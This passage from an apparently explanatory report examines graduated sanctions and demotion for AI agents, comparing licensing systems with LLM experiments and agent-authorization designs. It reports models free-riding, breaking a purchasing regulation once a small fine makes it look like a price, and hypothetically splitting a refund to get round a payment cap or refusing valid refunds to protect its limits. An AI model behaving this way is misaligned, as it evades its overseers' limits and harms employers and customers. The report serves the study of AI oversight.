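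The prompts may matter even more. In the version of the game Teo used for this comparison, the prompt described how players earn tokens but included no instruction to earn as many as possible. The companies in the market experiment had an explicit goal that the fines made harder to reach, while these players had to supply their own. If an agent needs a goal before a penalty can affect it, punishment should have less effect in this game.

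Teo's other results suggest that the models didn't plan ahead. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. When the prompt announced the last round, the largest model still contributed its usual amount in all but one setting, although a selfish player would have no reason to contribute then. An agent that ignores the last round will probably also ignore the threat of a harsher sanction.

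This may not hold for stronger models. The largest model in Teo's experiment had 32 billion parameters, and Teo cites a benchmark in which cooperation among 25 other models collapsed in the final round of a game with a known end. Teo's paper is also a single-author draft that tested only one model family.

### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds whether to join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Members of the group with sanctions could pay one token to give another member a token or take three away. If everyone in that group contributed all 20 of their tokens, each earned 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

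The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human figures, including the 93% from the final rounds, come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
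| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Three of the five reasoning setups avoided the group with sanctions more often than not, but o3-mini at medium effort chose it every time. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, so more runs could easily change them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

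An agent that avoids sanctions may still respond to them. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. A selfish person would reason the same way. A player who reasons this way might well contribute if it couldn't leave the group with sanctions, although this experiment doesn't test that. Some agents may also have left because the other group was simpler, since agents whose cooperation declined cited a group's simplicity more often than cooperative agents did.

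A deployer can avoid offering its agent this choice by applying the same spending limit to every way the agent can move money.

The ordinary models cooperated mostly by rewarding each other, so their high contributions are weak evidence that punishment works on them. The software also shuffled the players' names every round, so no agent could recognize a repeat offender. Sanctions therefore couldn't grow with a player's record the way they do under a driver's license points system.

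These two public goods experiments answer different questions from the market experiment. Teo used models as substitutes for human subjects and found them to be poor substitutes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied the agents themselves, but other players in the same game decided whom to sanction. In the market experiment, an outside program enforced a rule against each company for its own conduct, which is much closer to what a licensing authority or an employer does.

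### A fine written into the prompt

A deployer could also tell an agent what happens if it breaks a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how 12 language models respond to such information. Each model played a purchasing assistant that recommends suppliers to a company's staff. Its prompt mentioned an environmental regulation that favored certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

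Obeying the rule therefore cost the company $2,400. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the fine for breaking it. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible", and the large one was $7,200, with an audit "likely". The researchers assume that "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "likely" an 80% chance, which makes the expected fines $480 and $5,760. An assistant that cared only about the company's money would break the rule when the fine was small and obey it when the fine was large.

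The table shows how often six of the models recommended a certified supplier. In the version worded as a command, the state "requires" certified suppliers, while in the version worded as information, it has only passed a regulation that covers such purchases.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Information, no fine | Information, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
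| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

Adding a small fine often made the models less likely to obey. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the economists Gneezy and Rustichini's finding that parents picked up their children late more often after daycare centers introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late.

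The pattern is clearest in Gemini 3 Flash. When the prompt worded the rule as a command, the model obeyed it every time with no fine, 34% of the time with the small fine and every time with the large one. The deterrence condition predicts the rise in compliance from the small fine to the large one, but not the drop from no fine to the small fine, because an extra cost should never make a violation more attractive. The model apparently treated the rule as an order when there was no fine, and weighed the fine against the gain from breaking the rule when there was one.

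Okamoto and colleagues overstate this result when they write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. Compliance stayed at 100% in five of the 12 models when the prompt combined a command with a small fine. The researchers also ran each combination only 25 times, so drops of a few points could be chance. The drops for Gemini 3 Flash and for Gemma 4, which went from 100% to 48%, are much too large to be chance.

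The researchers also tested two other theories of why people obey. One, legitimacy theory, holds that people follow rules from an authority they accept, whatever the penalty. That fits models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which usually obeyed however the prompt worded the rule, but not Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok obeyed 92% of the time when the prompt said the state "expects" certified suppliers and 24% when it said the state "recommends" them, although the small fine was the same.

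The other theory is that we learn what is normal from laws and other people's behavior. When an employee mentioned that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The employee also said the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind, so the message was partly an instruction. Stories about local activists criticizing uncertified purchases raised average compliance to 94%, compared with 69% for the regulation alone, although they carried no threat of a penalty.

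These models respond to descriptions of disapproval, at least in a prompt, though that doesn't mean they care what the activists think. The distinction may not matter to a deployer if the effect is reliable, but a single sentence about a deadline undid most of this obedience. When the prompt worded the rule as information with a small fine and the employee needed the toner quickly, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time. The strongest instruction to follow the law regardless of what users ask fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

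### Who pays the fine

In this experiment the company paid the fine, not the assistant. The prompt included an instruction to be careful with the company's money, so a fine was one more cost for the assistant to weigh. The results show how an agent might treat its employer's legal risks, but not how it would react to losing some of its own authority.

They still suggest a risk in explaining an escalation ladder to an agent. Suppose a deployer adds to the refund agent's prompt that a third wrong refund in a week will cut its spending limit. An agent that weighs penalties against the benefits of breaking a rule might become less careful about the first two. Graduated sanctions deliberately begin with small penalties, and a small penalty led Gemini to calculate whether to follow the rule. No experiment described here tested such a prompt, but Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the size of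 penalties out of the prompt for models like Gemini and Gemma.

The market experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because its notices mentioned penalties and collusion fell. The two results are easier to reconcile if the agents in both experiments weighed the fine against the gain. The market fines could exceed the gain from collusion, while the fine in the purchasing experiment was far smaller than the savings.

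Asking an agent to check its work may take less effort than penalizing it. In a second round of the purchasing experiment, an employee asked the assistant to double-check its recommendation, without mentioning the rule. Many assistants that had broken the rule then switched to a certified supplier, while those that had obeyed it kept their answer 80 to 100% of the time. Such a request resembles the small first sanctions that Ostrom described.

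The neutral question worked less well when an employee had pushed for the violation. Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of its spontaneous violations after the question, but only 20% of those that followed a complaint about a tight budget. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, tended to abandon correct answers and keep wrong ones.

Reviewers could catch many of these violations by reading the explanations. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the assistant mentioned the regulation and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. But Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, two of the more obedient models, had the highest share of violations with no mention of the regulation. A refund agent that misunderstands the policy would give no clue either, because it wouldn't know it was breaking a rule.

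### What a test of demotion would need

None of these experiments narrowed an agent's authority step by step in response to its mistakes. The suspensions in the market came closest, but the companies there broke a rule that was costing them money. A refund agent that misreads a receipt gains nothing from the error, so a threat could help only by making it more careful, and the experiments didn't measure whether threats do that.

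A deployer could find out with its own records. It could take 10,000 past refund requests whose correct outcome it knows and run them through four versions of the same agent:

| Version | Spending limit | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $500 | Nothing |
| Limited | $100, which the payment system enforces | Nothing |
| Informed | $500 | A description of the agent's last three errors |
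| Threatened | $500 | The same description, and a warning that another error will cut the limit to $100 |

The limited version should lose less money through incapacitation, because the payment system blocks large refunds, even if it makes just as many errors on small ones. If the informed version makes fewer errors than the unchanged one, the description of past errors is working as correction. The threatened version would provide evidence of deterrence only if it made fewer errors than the informed one. If the unchanged agent makes 100 errors, another version could easily make 90 by chance, but 60 would be hard to explain by chance.

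The deployer should also count the refunds that each version wrongly refuses. An agent that treats another error as a threat to its task could protect its limit by refusing valid refunds, so it would make fewer wrong payments but provide worse service.

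## Stepwise limits on driverless cars and software agents

California has done something close to narrowing an agent's authority step by step with driverless taxis, which the experiments did not do. Taxi companies need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can limit or withdraw them. Several designs for software agents include similar steps, but their designers have hardly tested them.

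### Cruise's smaller fleet and its suspension

On the night of August 17, 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, injuring its passenger. The DMV was investigating several incidents involving Cruise's cars and asked the company to halve its fleet immediately. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the investigation was over and the company had taken corrective action.

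Hull (2023) reported that officials had ordered the cut, but the DMV described it as a request in its own statement, which the local news site Mission Local reprinted. The DMV also reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so the request was hard to refuse.

Halving a fleet should roughly halve its crashes, because the cars make half as many trips, but it doesn't make any single car safer. Similarly, a deployer that caps its refund agent at 100 refunds a day limits the number of wrong refunds without making the agent more accurate.

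The next serious crash happened on October 2, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). A non-Cruise car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again, and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for testing without a driver, effective immediately.

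The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits for two main reasons. It said that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. These problems need different remedies. Engineers can change how a car behaves after a collision, but that wouldn't make the company more honest with its regulator. Likewise, when a refund agent makes errors and its deployer hides them, restricting the agent limits the damage from the errors. It addresses the concealment only by putting pressure on the deployer, as arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner.

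The DMV based the suspension entirely on the October crash and the missing footage, and its order doesn't mention the August incidents. The suspension was therefore not a second step after the fleet cut. Cruise lost its permits because of one very serious event, much as a drunk driver in Germany loses his license without first receiving two letters.

According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, a person who can take over the car. The suspension had no end date and required Cruise to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, like the FAA's indefinite suspension of a pilot whose skills are in doubt.

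Cruise then went further than the DMV required. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported that the company had stopped all its driverless cars to earn public trust. General Motors ended its funding of the taxi business in December 2024, so the case offers little evidence about how a gradual return would have gone. It also can't show whether the fleet cut prevented any crashes, because the cut applied to one company and lasted less than ten weeks before the suspension.

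### California's notices and restrictions

The California DMV, which had to ask for a smaller fleet in 2023, can now impose one under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others are taking effect in stages.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the emergency response provisions as in force since that day.

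The notice goes to the company because there is no driver to ticket. It also makes sense to record the violation against the company, since a car that runs a red light probably shares its software with the rest of the fleet. But a large company may not worry much about a notice. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that even a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to one. He saw some validity in the argument that recording violations is enough, and thought that what matters is what happens afterward.

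Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 800 cars that each earn $300 a day. Thirty tickets at $300 each would cost it $9,000. If 30 notices instead led the DMV to halve the fleet for a month, the company would lose 400 × $300 × 30 = $3.6 million in revenue. The prospect of that loss can deter the company, though not the cars themselves.

The DMV may impose "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem doesn't call for a full suspension or revocation. Most of the restrictions it lists have close counterparts for a refund agent.

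| Restriction on driverless cars | Counterpart for a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Fewer cars a day in an area | Fewer refunds a day |
| Only certain places, road types or weather | Only certain products or types of claim |
| Shorter hours | Only when staff are on duty |
| A test driver or support worker in the car | A person who approves each refund |
| Lower speed | A lower limit per refund |

The DMV's announcement mentions speed and the list in the adopted text doesn't, but the two are compatible because the text says the list isn't complete.

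The rules don't rank these restrictions or set the number of notices that leads to one, so a company can't predict its next sanction as Anna could by counting her points. But the DMV can choose a restriction that fits the fault. If a company's cars fail only in fog, keeping them off foggy roads prevents more harm per lost trip than halving the fleet would.

The rules also cover faults in a particular version of a product. If the federal road safety agency has an open recall on a company's driving system, the DMV can immediately suspend the cars covered by the recall, but no others. Similarly, a deployer could restrict every session that uses a faulty tool and leave its other agents alone.

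The California DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. If the company requests a hearing within ten days, the restriction can't take effect until the department has held it and decided. In an imminent hazard, the DMV can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The 21-day limit is shorter than the 60 days a grounded pilot may have to wait, but the hearing officer is the DMV's director or an employee the director chooses, whereas the pilot's appeal goes to a separate agency.

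A restriction has no fixed length. The company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem and, once satisfied, the DMV must lift the restriction.

Companies must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service with ordinary-sized cars. Later they need the DMV's approval to add new areas, road types or hours, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.

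Tests over those distances catch common faults much better than rare ones. If a dangerous error occurs once every 500,000 miles on average, the chance that it won't appear in 50,000 miles is about e⁻⁰·¹, or 90%. A pedestrian trapped under a car after a collision is probably the kind of situation that testing misses. This is a reason to keep the power to restrict a fleet after it has passed its tests, or an agent after it has passed a trial on ordinary refunds.

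It is too early to know whether notices or restrictions make driverless cars safer. The companies now have to report the miles their cars travel, so the DMV can compare notices per mile. A drop in that rate could still be due to fewer patrols rather than safer driving.

### Automatic demotion and human promotion

California can restrict a driverless-car company immediately but makes it apply for more freedom. Some designs for software agents have the same asymmetry. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a system in which an agent earns authority separately for each skill. For example, a refund agent might answer delivery questions on its own while a person still approves its refunds. Both work for Pheo, the company behind the system.

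An agent starts each skill by only observing. It then moves through three levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Proposes actions | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts alone, with continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

The system divides the agent's work into groups of consecutive outputs and measures the share that a person had to correct. To be promoted, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a set threshold and lower than it was three groups earlier. If the deployer has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorize the promotion. The system demotes the agent automatically if the correction rate rises above another threshold, or if requests become too different from those the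 agent has seen before.

In a hypothetical example, a refund agent is assessed on each group of 100 refunds. It can be promoted if the group needed two corrections or fewer, and it is demoted if the group needed more than five.

| Group | Corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Needs approval for every refund |
| 2 | 4 | Still needs approval |
| 3 | 3 | Still needs approval |
| 4 | 2 | Qualifies, and a supervisor lets it act alone |
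| 5 | 7 | The system demotes it automatically |
| 6 | 3 | Needs approval again |
| 7 | 2 | Doesn't qualify, because group 4 was just as good |
| 8 | 2 | Qualifies, because group 5 was worse, but needs a new authorization |

Group 7 shows a flaw in the formula. The agent did well enough to act alone, but it hadn't improved on its earlier result. An agent with no corrections would never qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. A deployer could fix this by dropping the improvement condition for agents already well under the threshold.

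Chance also matters when groups are small. An agent that gets 2% of its refunds wrong will make six or more errors in about 1.6% of groups of 100 refunds. If it handles 400 refunds a day and a reviewer catches every error, the system will demote it by chance about once every 16 days.

That may be acceptable, because a mistaken demotion is often cheaper than a missed fault. The refund agent issues 100 larger refunds a day, averaging $200 each, and having a person approve them costs $100 a day. If a fault raises the agent's error rate to 10%, the reviews prevent $2,000 in losses a day. If the agent is fine and makes one error in 1,000, they prevent only $20. Demotion therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of a fault is above about 4%. No arbitrator would uphold a worker's dismissal on such weak evidence, but an agent has no wages to lose. Promotion deserves a stricter test because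 promoting a faulty agent exposes customers and the company to the full cost of the fault.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a bigger weakness, which is that the correction rate falls both when the agent improves and when the reviewer stops paying attention. They recommend occasionally planting errors to test the reviewer. If a deployer adds 20 refunds it knows to be wrong and the reviewer catches 12, the reviewer is finding about 60% of errors. Three corrections in a group would then suggest about five real errors.

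They also distinguish three reasons why quality scores might drop. The agent may have become worse, the person it learned from may have changed methods, or the standard for judging the work may have changed. If a store cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, staff will start correcting refunds that would have been right the week before. Demoting the agent would limit the damage, but the fix is to tell it about the new policy.

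In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, Weber and Taneja had one language model write answers based on a professional's methods and another score them. The average score was 0.717 out of 1 when the system could only look up the professional's material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into explicit guidance. When the topics shifted, the score dropped to 0.930, and a different way of combining answers brought it back to 0.957. They report no confidence intervals, and the pilot never demoted an agent, so it gives no evidence that automatic demotion reduces harm.

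In July 2026, OpenAI described taking a long-running model out of internal use and later restoring limited access with more monitoring. It began with the heaviest step and then eased it, which makes sense when nobody yet knows how far a problem extends. Because OpenAI was restricting its own model, the case is closer to an employer suspending a worker than to a licensing authority suspending a licence. One episode isn't enough to separate the effect of the limits from that of the monitoring or any repairs.

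### Quarantine for broken agents

Johnson's proposal for shared knowledge bases treats a broken agent differently from one that someone is using to cheat. Agents that break the rules face warnings, then limits on how often they can act, then the loss of privileges, and eventually a ban. Colluding with other agents to manipulate a vote counts more heavily than submitting poor content. At the higher steps the system notifies the deployer, which can pause the agent, fix it and restart it.

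Agents that merely malfunction go into quarantine. Their votes carry less weight and their contributions wait in a low-priority queue for review, but quarantine doesn't move them up the ladder. A deployer that knows its agent is faulty can also request quarantine. If the deployer doesn't repair the agent in time, the agent moves to the ordinary ladder. The FAA makes a similar distinction when a pilot agrees to training and then fails to complete it.

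Quarantine encourages deployers to report faults early, because doing so can protect the agent's record. It also protects everyone else from broken agents, which can do as much damage as malicious ones and are hard to distinguish from them.

Under Johnson's test, random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favor bad content suggest an intention to manipulate. Entropy is one way to measure how random the errors are, and it is high when they are spread across many types. If an agent makes 12 errors, the entropy is two bits if there are three of each of four types, and zero if all 12 are of one type.

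Many ordinary software faults would fail this test. Suppose a refund agent reads the date 04/05 as April 5 when the customer meant May 4. It will make the same kind of error every time and some customers will consistently benefit, so the errors will look deliberate. A dishonest agent, by contrast, could add some random errors to look broken. Finding the cause, as the FAA inspector did with Ben, is slower than measuring a pattern but much more reliable.

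Johnson ran the system 30 times in each of two simulated settings, with 100 agents, ten of them broken. His ladder was never used, whereas the one in the market experiment led to hundreds of fines. He suggests that sanctions may have been unnecessary because the system already gave less weight to the votes of agents with poor records, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. He didn't test quarantine separately.

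Johnson reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents received a sanction above the first level in one setting and 6.8% in the other, but also that no agent received any sanction. These statements contradict each other if the terms mean what he says they do, and the rates stayed exactly the same when he removed sanctions from the simulation. The figures therefore don't show how often the ladder would punish the wrong agent.

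### Limits that follow the evidence

An agent can also become less trustworthy without making a mistake. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent should have only as much authority as current evidence supports, up to a ceiling set by its deployer. The paper distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. If a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market and prices then become volatile, the test results are still valid, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will trade now. The system could lower the agent's position limits, require a person to approve its trades, or restrict it to making recommendations.

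This is more like closing a mountain road in a snowstorm than demoting a driver or worker, because the agent did nothing wrong. Shajari's system would also consider the agent's behavior, including how reliably it uses tools and follows policy, so the agent's record would be one reason among several to narrow its authority. That authority can grow again when new evidence supports it.

Shajari's approach also shows why a single ladder may not work for an agent. He calls one set of permissions narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. Suppose a deployer cuts an agent's limit from $500 to $100 per refund but raises its rate from 100 to 400 refunds a day. Its maximum daily payout falls from $50,000 to $40,000, but it can make four times as many errors, so neither setting is narrower than the other. If the steps of a ladder mix different kinds of limits, an agent could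 move up a step and become more dangerous in some way.

Demotion also has to apply to actions the system has already approved. The refund agent might get approval for a $400 refund at 10:00, and the payment waits in a queue. At 10:05 the deployer cuts the agent's limit to $100. If the payment program checks only whether the refund was approved, the money still goes out at 10:10. Shajari gives each set of permissions a version number and attaches it to every approval. The payment program then rejects the refund because its approval has an old version number.

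Limits on a software agent need a checkpoint that the agent can't avoid. Shajari cites Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which applies fixed rules to each request that an agent sends through a gateway. Amazon is describing its own product here and doesn't measure what it prevents. Such a gateway could enforce a lower refund limit, but checking requests one at a time doesn't provide graduated sanctions, or a way for them to expire or be appealed. The deployer would still have to decide when an agent's record justifies a lower limit.

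Shajari tested his design with scenarios in a simulated trading system. The system narrowed and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored some changes that shouldn't affect authority, and rejected outdated approvals before they reached the simulated broker. The tests didn't cover narrowing an agent's authority because of its own behavior, which is the case closest to a driver's penalty points. Shajari doesn't claim that the results hold outside trading.

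### Which features the designs keep

The California rules and the three designs differ most in how a restriction ends.

| System | Proportionality | Escalation ladder | Expiry | Appeal | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Restriction can fit the fault | No fixed order of steps | Ends when the company shows a fix | Hearing within the DMV | None yet for the 2026 rules |
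| Weber and Taneja | Limits apply to one skill, based on the error rate and not the cost of errors | Four published levels | Only recent groups of outputs count | The agent has to qualify again | Pilot didn't test demotion |
| Johnson | Serious violations count for more | Warning to ban, with quarantine outside it | Violations count within a set period, and old conduct loses weight by a formula | Later diagnosis can correct a wrong classification | Ladder never used |
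| Shajari | Policy sets limits of several kinds | Authority recalculated, with no fixed steps | Evidence stops counting when it no longer applies | New evidence can restore authority | Simulated trading, without behavior-based limits |

All four systems give an agent or company that has fixed its fault some way to be reinstated, but they offer less to one that had no fault. A company that the DMV restricts by mistake has no deficiency to correct, so its best option is the hearing. A refund agent that the Digital Apprentice demotes by mistake can qualify again, but only after staff have reviewed several hundred more refunds and a supervisor has signed off.

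## Proportionality and escalation for AI agents

If the clerk Dana made three wrong refunds, an arbitrator would consider whether she understood the rule, how long she had worked at the store and whether she was sorry. If an agent made the same errors under Weber and Taneja's system, the software's response would depend mainly on how often people had to correct the agent's work. The arbitrator's response is proportionate partly to how much Dana is to blame, while the software's is proportionate to how often the agent is likely to be wrong in future.

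### Blame and expected harm

Blame depends on what someone did and why, so intent, remorse and past service all affect it. Expected harm is the chance of another error multiplied by the harm that error would do. The two often rise together. A pilot who crosses a runway line on purpose deserves more blame than one who crosses it by mistake, and is probably more likely to do it again. But a clerk who misreads receipts because her eyesight is failing has done nothing wrong, and the store still can't let her issue refunds alone because she is likely to misread more.

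The human systems mix the two in different proportions.

| System | Parts that rest mostly on expected harm | Parts that rest mostly on blame |
|---|---|---|
| German license points | More points for more dangerous offenses; withdrawal at eight points | Almost none |
| British license points | Ban at 12 points; new tests for new drivers | Almost none (the hardship plea concerns neither) |
| Arbitration and the Douglas factors | Seriousness of the harm; potential for rehabilitation; whether a lighter sanction would be enough | Good faith; provocation; whether the worker knew the rule |
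| FAA | Re-examination; indefinite suspension; whether the pilot is able to comply | Heavier penalties for reckless and intentional violations |

German courts have been unusually clear about the purpose of the driver points system. A Bavarian court described it as protection from drivers who repeatedly break the rules (Gesetze Bayern, 2020). According to a headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the legislature didn't intend the steps of the ladder to work as warnings. An arbitrator would be unlikely to accept that argument from Dana's store about its own disciplinary steps.

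Intent is the hardest part of blame to apply to software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that much of the law bases liability on intent. Current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do, so these rules might let their users escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of state of mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree in part. They cite experiments in which agents stuck to goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the agent a legal person.

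A deployer can mostly set aside whether an agent intended a violation, because it needs to know what the agent will do next. Suppose the payment system caps refunds at $100 and the agent pays a customer $400 in four parts. The cap doesn't work, whether or not the agent meant to get around it, and the deployer should suspect every other limit of the same kind. That justifies skipping several steps of escalation. A misread receipt doesn't, because it is evidence only about how the agent reads receipts.

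### When human approval pays for itself

The cost of errors can tell a deployer when to demote an agent. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check a large refund, which costs the store $5, and a wrong refund costs it $500. If the agent acts alone with an error rate of r, the store expects to lose r × $500 on each refund. If a person approves every refund and catches every error, the store pays $5 instead. Approval is therefore cheaper when

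r × $500 > $5, or r > 1%

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves the general rule for an agent that chooses case by case whether to hand a decision to a person. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). That threshold is 99% here.

The store doesn't know r, so it has to estimate it. Three errors in 100 refunds suggest 3%, but 100 refunds are a small sample. A better estimate starts from what the store already believed, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose tests before launch suggested one error in 200 actions, and the store trusts them as much as it would trust a record of 200 real refunds. It can then add the new refunds to the old ones:

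estimated error rate = (1 + new errors) ÷ (200 + new refunds)

After 100 more refunds, the results look like this:

| New errors | Estimated error rate | Expected loss per refund without approval | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | $1.67 | Agent acts alone |
| 1 | 0.67% | $3.33 | Agent acts alone |
| 2 | 1.00% | $5.00 | Both cost the same |
| 3 | 1.33% | $6.67 | Human approval |
| 5 | 2.00% | $10.00 | Human approval |

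The third error changes the decision. A rule that requires approval after three wrong refunds would give the same result here, but it would also demote an agent that made three errors in 10,000 refunds, whose estimated error rate is about 0.04%.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recommends that a system adjust how much it relies on a language model as evidence about the model's performance accumulates, much as engineers have long handled noisy sensors and faulty software.

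The 1% threshold holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 60%, requiring approval saves money only when the error rate exceeds $5 ÷ (0.6 × $500), or about 1.67%. In that case, lowering the agent's spending limit may be a better demotion than adding an approval step.

The formula also takes past service into account. Dana's twenty years of good work might earn her some gratitude as well as showing that she usually gets things right, but an agent's past work counts only as evidence. If an agent has made 20 errors in 4,000 refunds, three more in the next 100 raise its estimated error rate only from 0.5% to 0.56%, so it keeps its authority. The store should still look into those three errors, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make three or more in 100 refunds only about 1.4% of the time.

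An agent can also lose the benefit of a good record overnight, because its deployer can change it far more abruptly than a worker changes. Shajari argues that a deployer who changes the model or the instructions shouldn't presume that the agent's old authority survives just because its identity is the same.

### What a single point total loses

The 1% threshold applies only to $500 refunds. If a check always costs $5, the threshold for other actions depends on how much a mistake would cost.

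| Action | Cost of an error | Approval pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit | $20 | 25% |
| Large refund | $500 | 1% |
| Payment to a supplier | $50,000 | 0.01% |

An agent with an estimated error rate of 1.33% on all three tasks should issue store credit on its own, get approval for large refunds and never pay suppliers on its own. It shouldn't have been paying suppliers on its own before its first error, because the store's original estimate of 0.5% was 50 times the 0.01% threshold for that task. The store sets each threshold in advance according to how serious an error would be, then updates the agent's estimated error rate based on how many errors it makes.

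For the most serious actions, no realistic record would be good enough. To be reasonably sure that an agent's error rate on supplier payments is below 0.01%, the store would need about 30,000 payments in a row without an error. Samani and Atkeson conclude that an independently verified mechanism should prevent errors that matter even when they are rare. One example would be a simple program that pays only invoices matching an existing order. They add that without such a mechanism, adjusting reliance on the agent can still keep the risk within a bound.

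A point system combines the seriousness and frequency of errors into one score. Suppose a wrong store credit adds one point to an agent's record and a wrong refund adds two. One agent makes six errors in 600 credits and another makes three errors in 100 refunds, so both have six points. Starting from the same prior, the first agent has an estimated error rate of about 0.9%, far below the 25% above which requiring approval saves money on credits. The second agent's estimated rate is 1.33%, which is above the threshold for refunds. If the store demotes both and the first agent gives 100 credits a day, the store will spend $500 a day on reviews to prevent about $17.50 in losses. If it demotes neither, it will lose more on wrong refunds than the reviews would have cost.

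A points total doesn't show which action went wrong, how many times the agent got it right, or how much harm the next error would do. Germany's authorities have a better reason to use a total, since they don't know how much each person drives and can't withdraw a license for phone calls alone.

Weber and Taneja's system grants authority separately for each skill. A deployer could also set each skill's demotion threshold according to how much harm an error would do. But evidence about one skill may bear on another. If refunds and store credit both depend on the same program for reading receipts, a fault in that program affects both. The deployer should then restrict every action that uses the program, which adding up points wouldn't do.

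### Why penalties for people rise with repetition

An agent's limits should tighten after repeated errors because the estimate of its error rate has gone up. The reason human penalties rise is less obvious, and *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) reviews economists' long effort to explain it. In the simplest theory of deterrence, the penalty should equal the harm, so that people break a rule only if they gain more than others lose. The same penalty works just as well the tenth time, and Miceli compares repeat crimes on this view to repeat purchases of a product. If society wants to stop an act altogether, it can set a high enough penalty for the first offense.

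One reason to punish first offenses lightly is that they are often accidents. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that a first offender may have acted "almost accidentally" and be very unlikely to reoffend, so a heavy penalty would be a waste. But Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, models law-abiding people who sometimes break a rule by accident, and finds that penalties should rise with repetition if the gain from the offense is large but fall if it is small.

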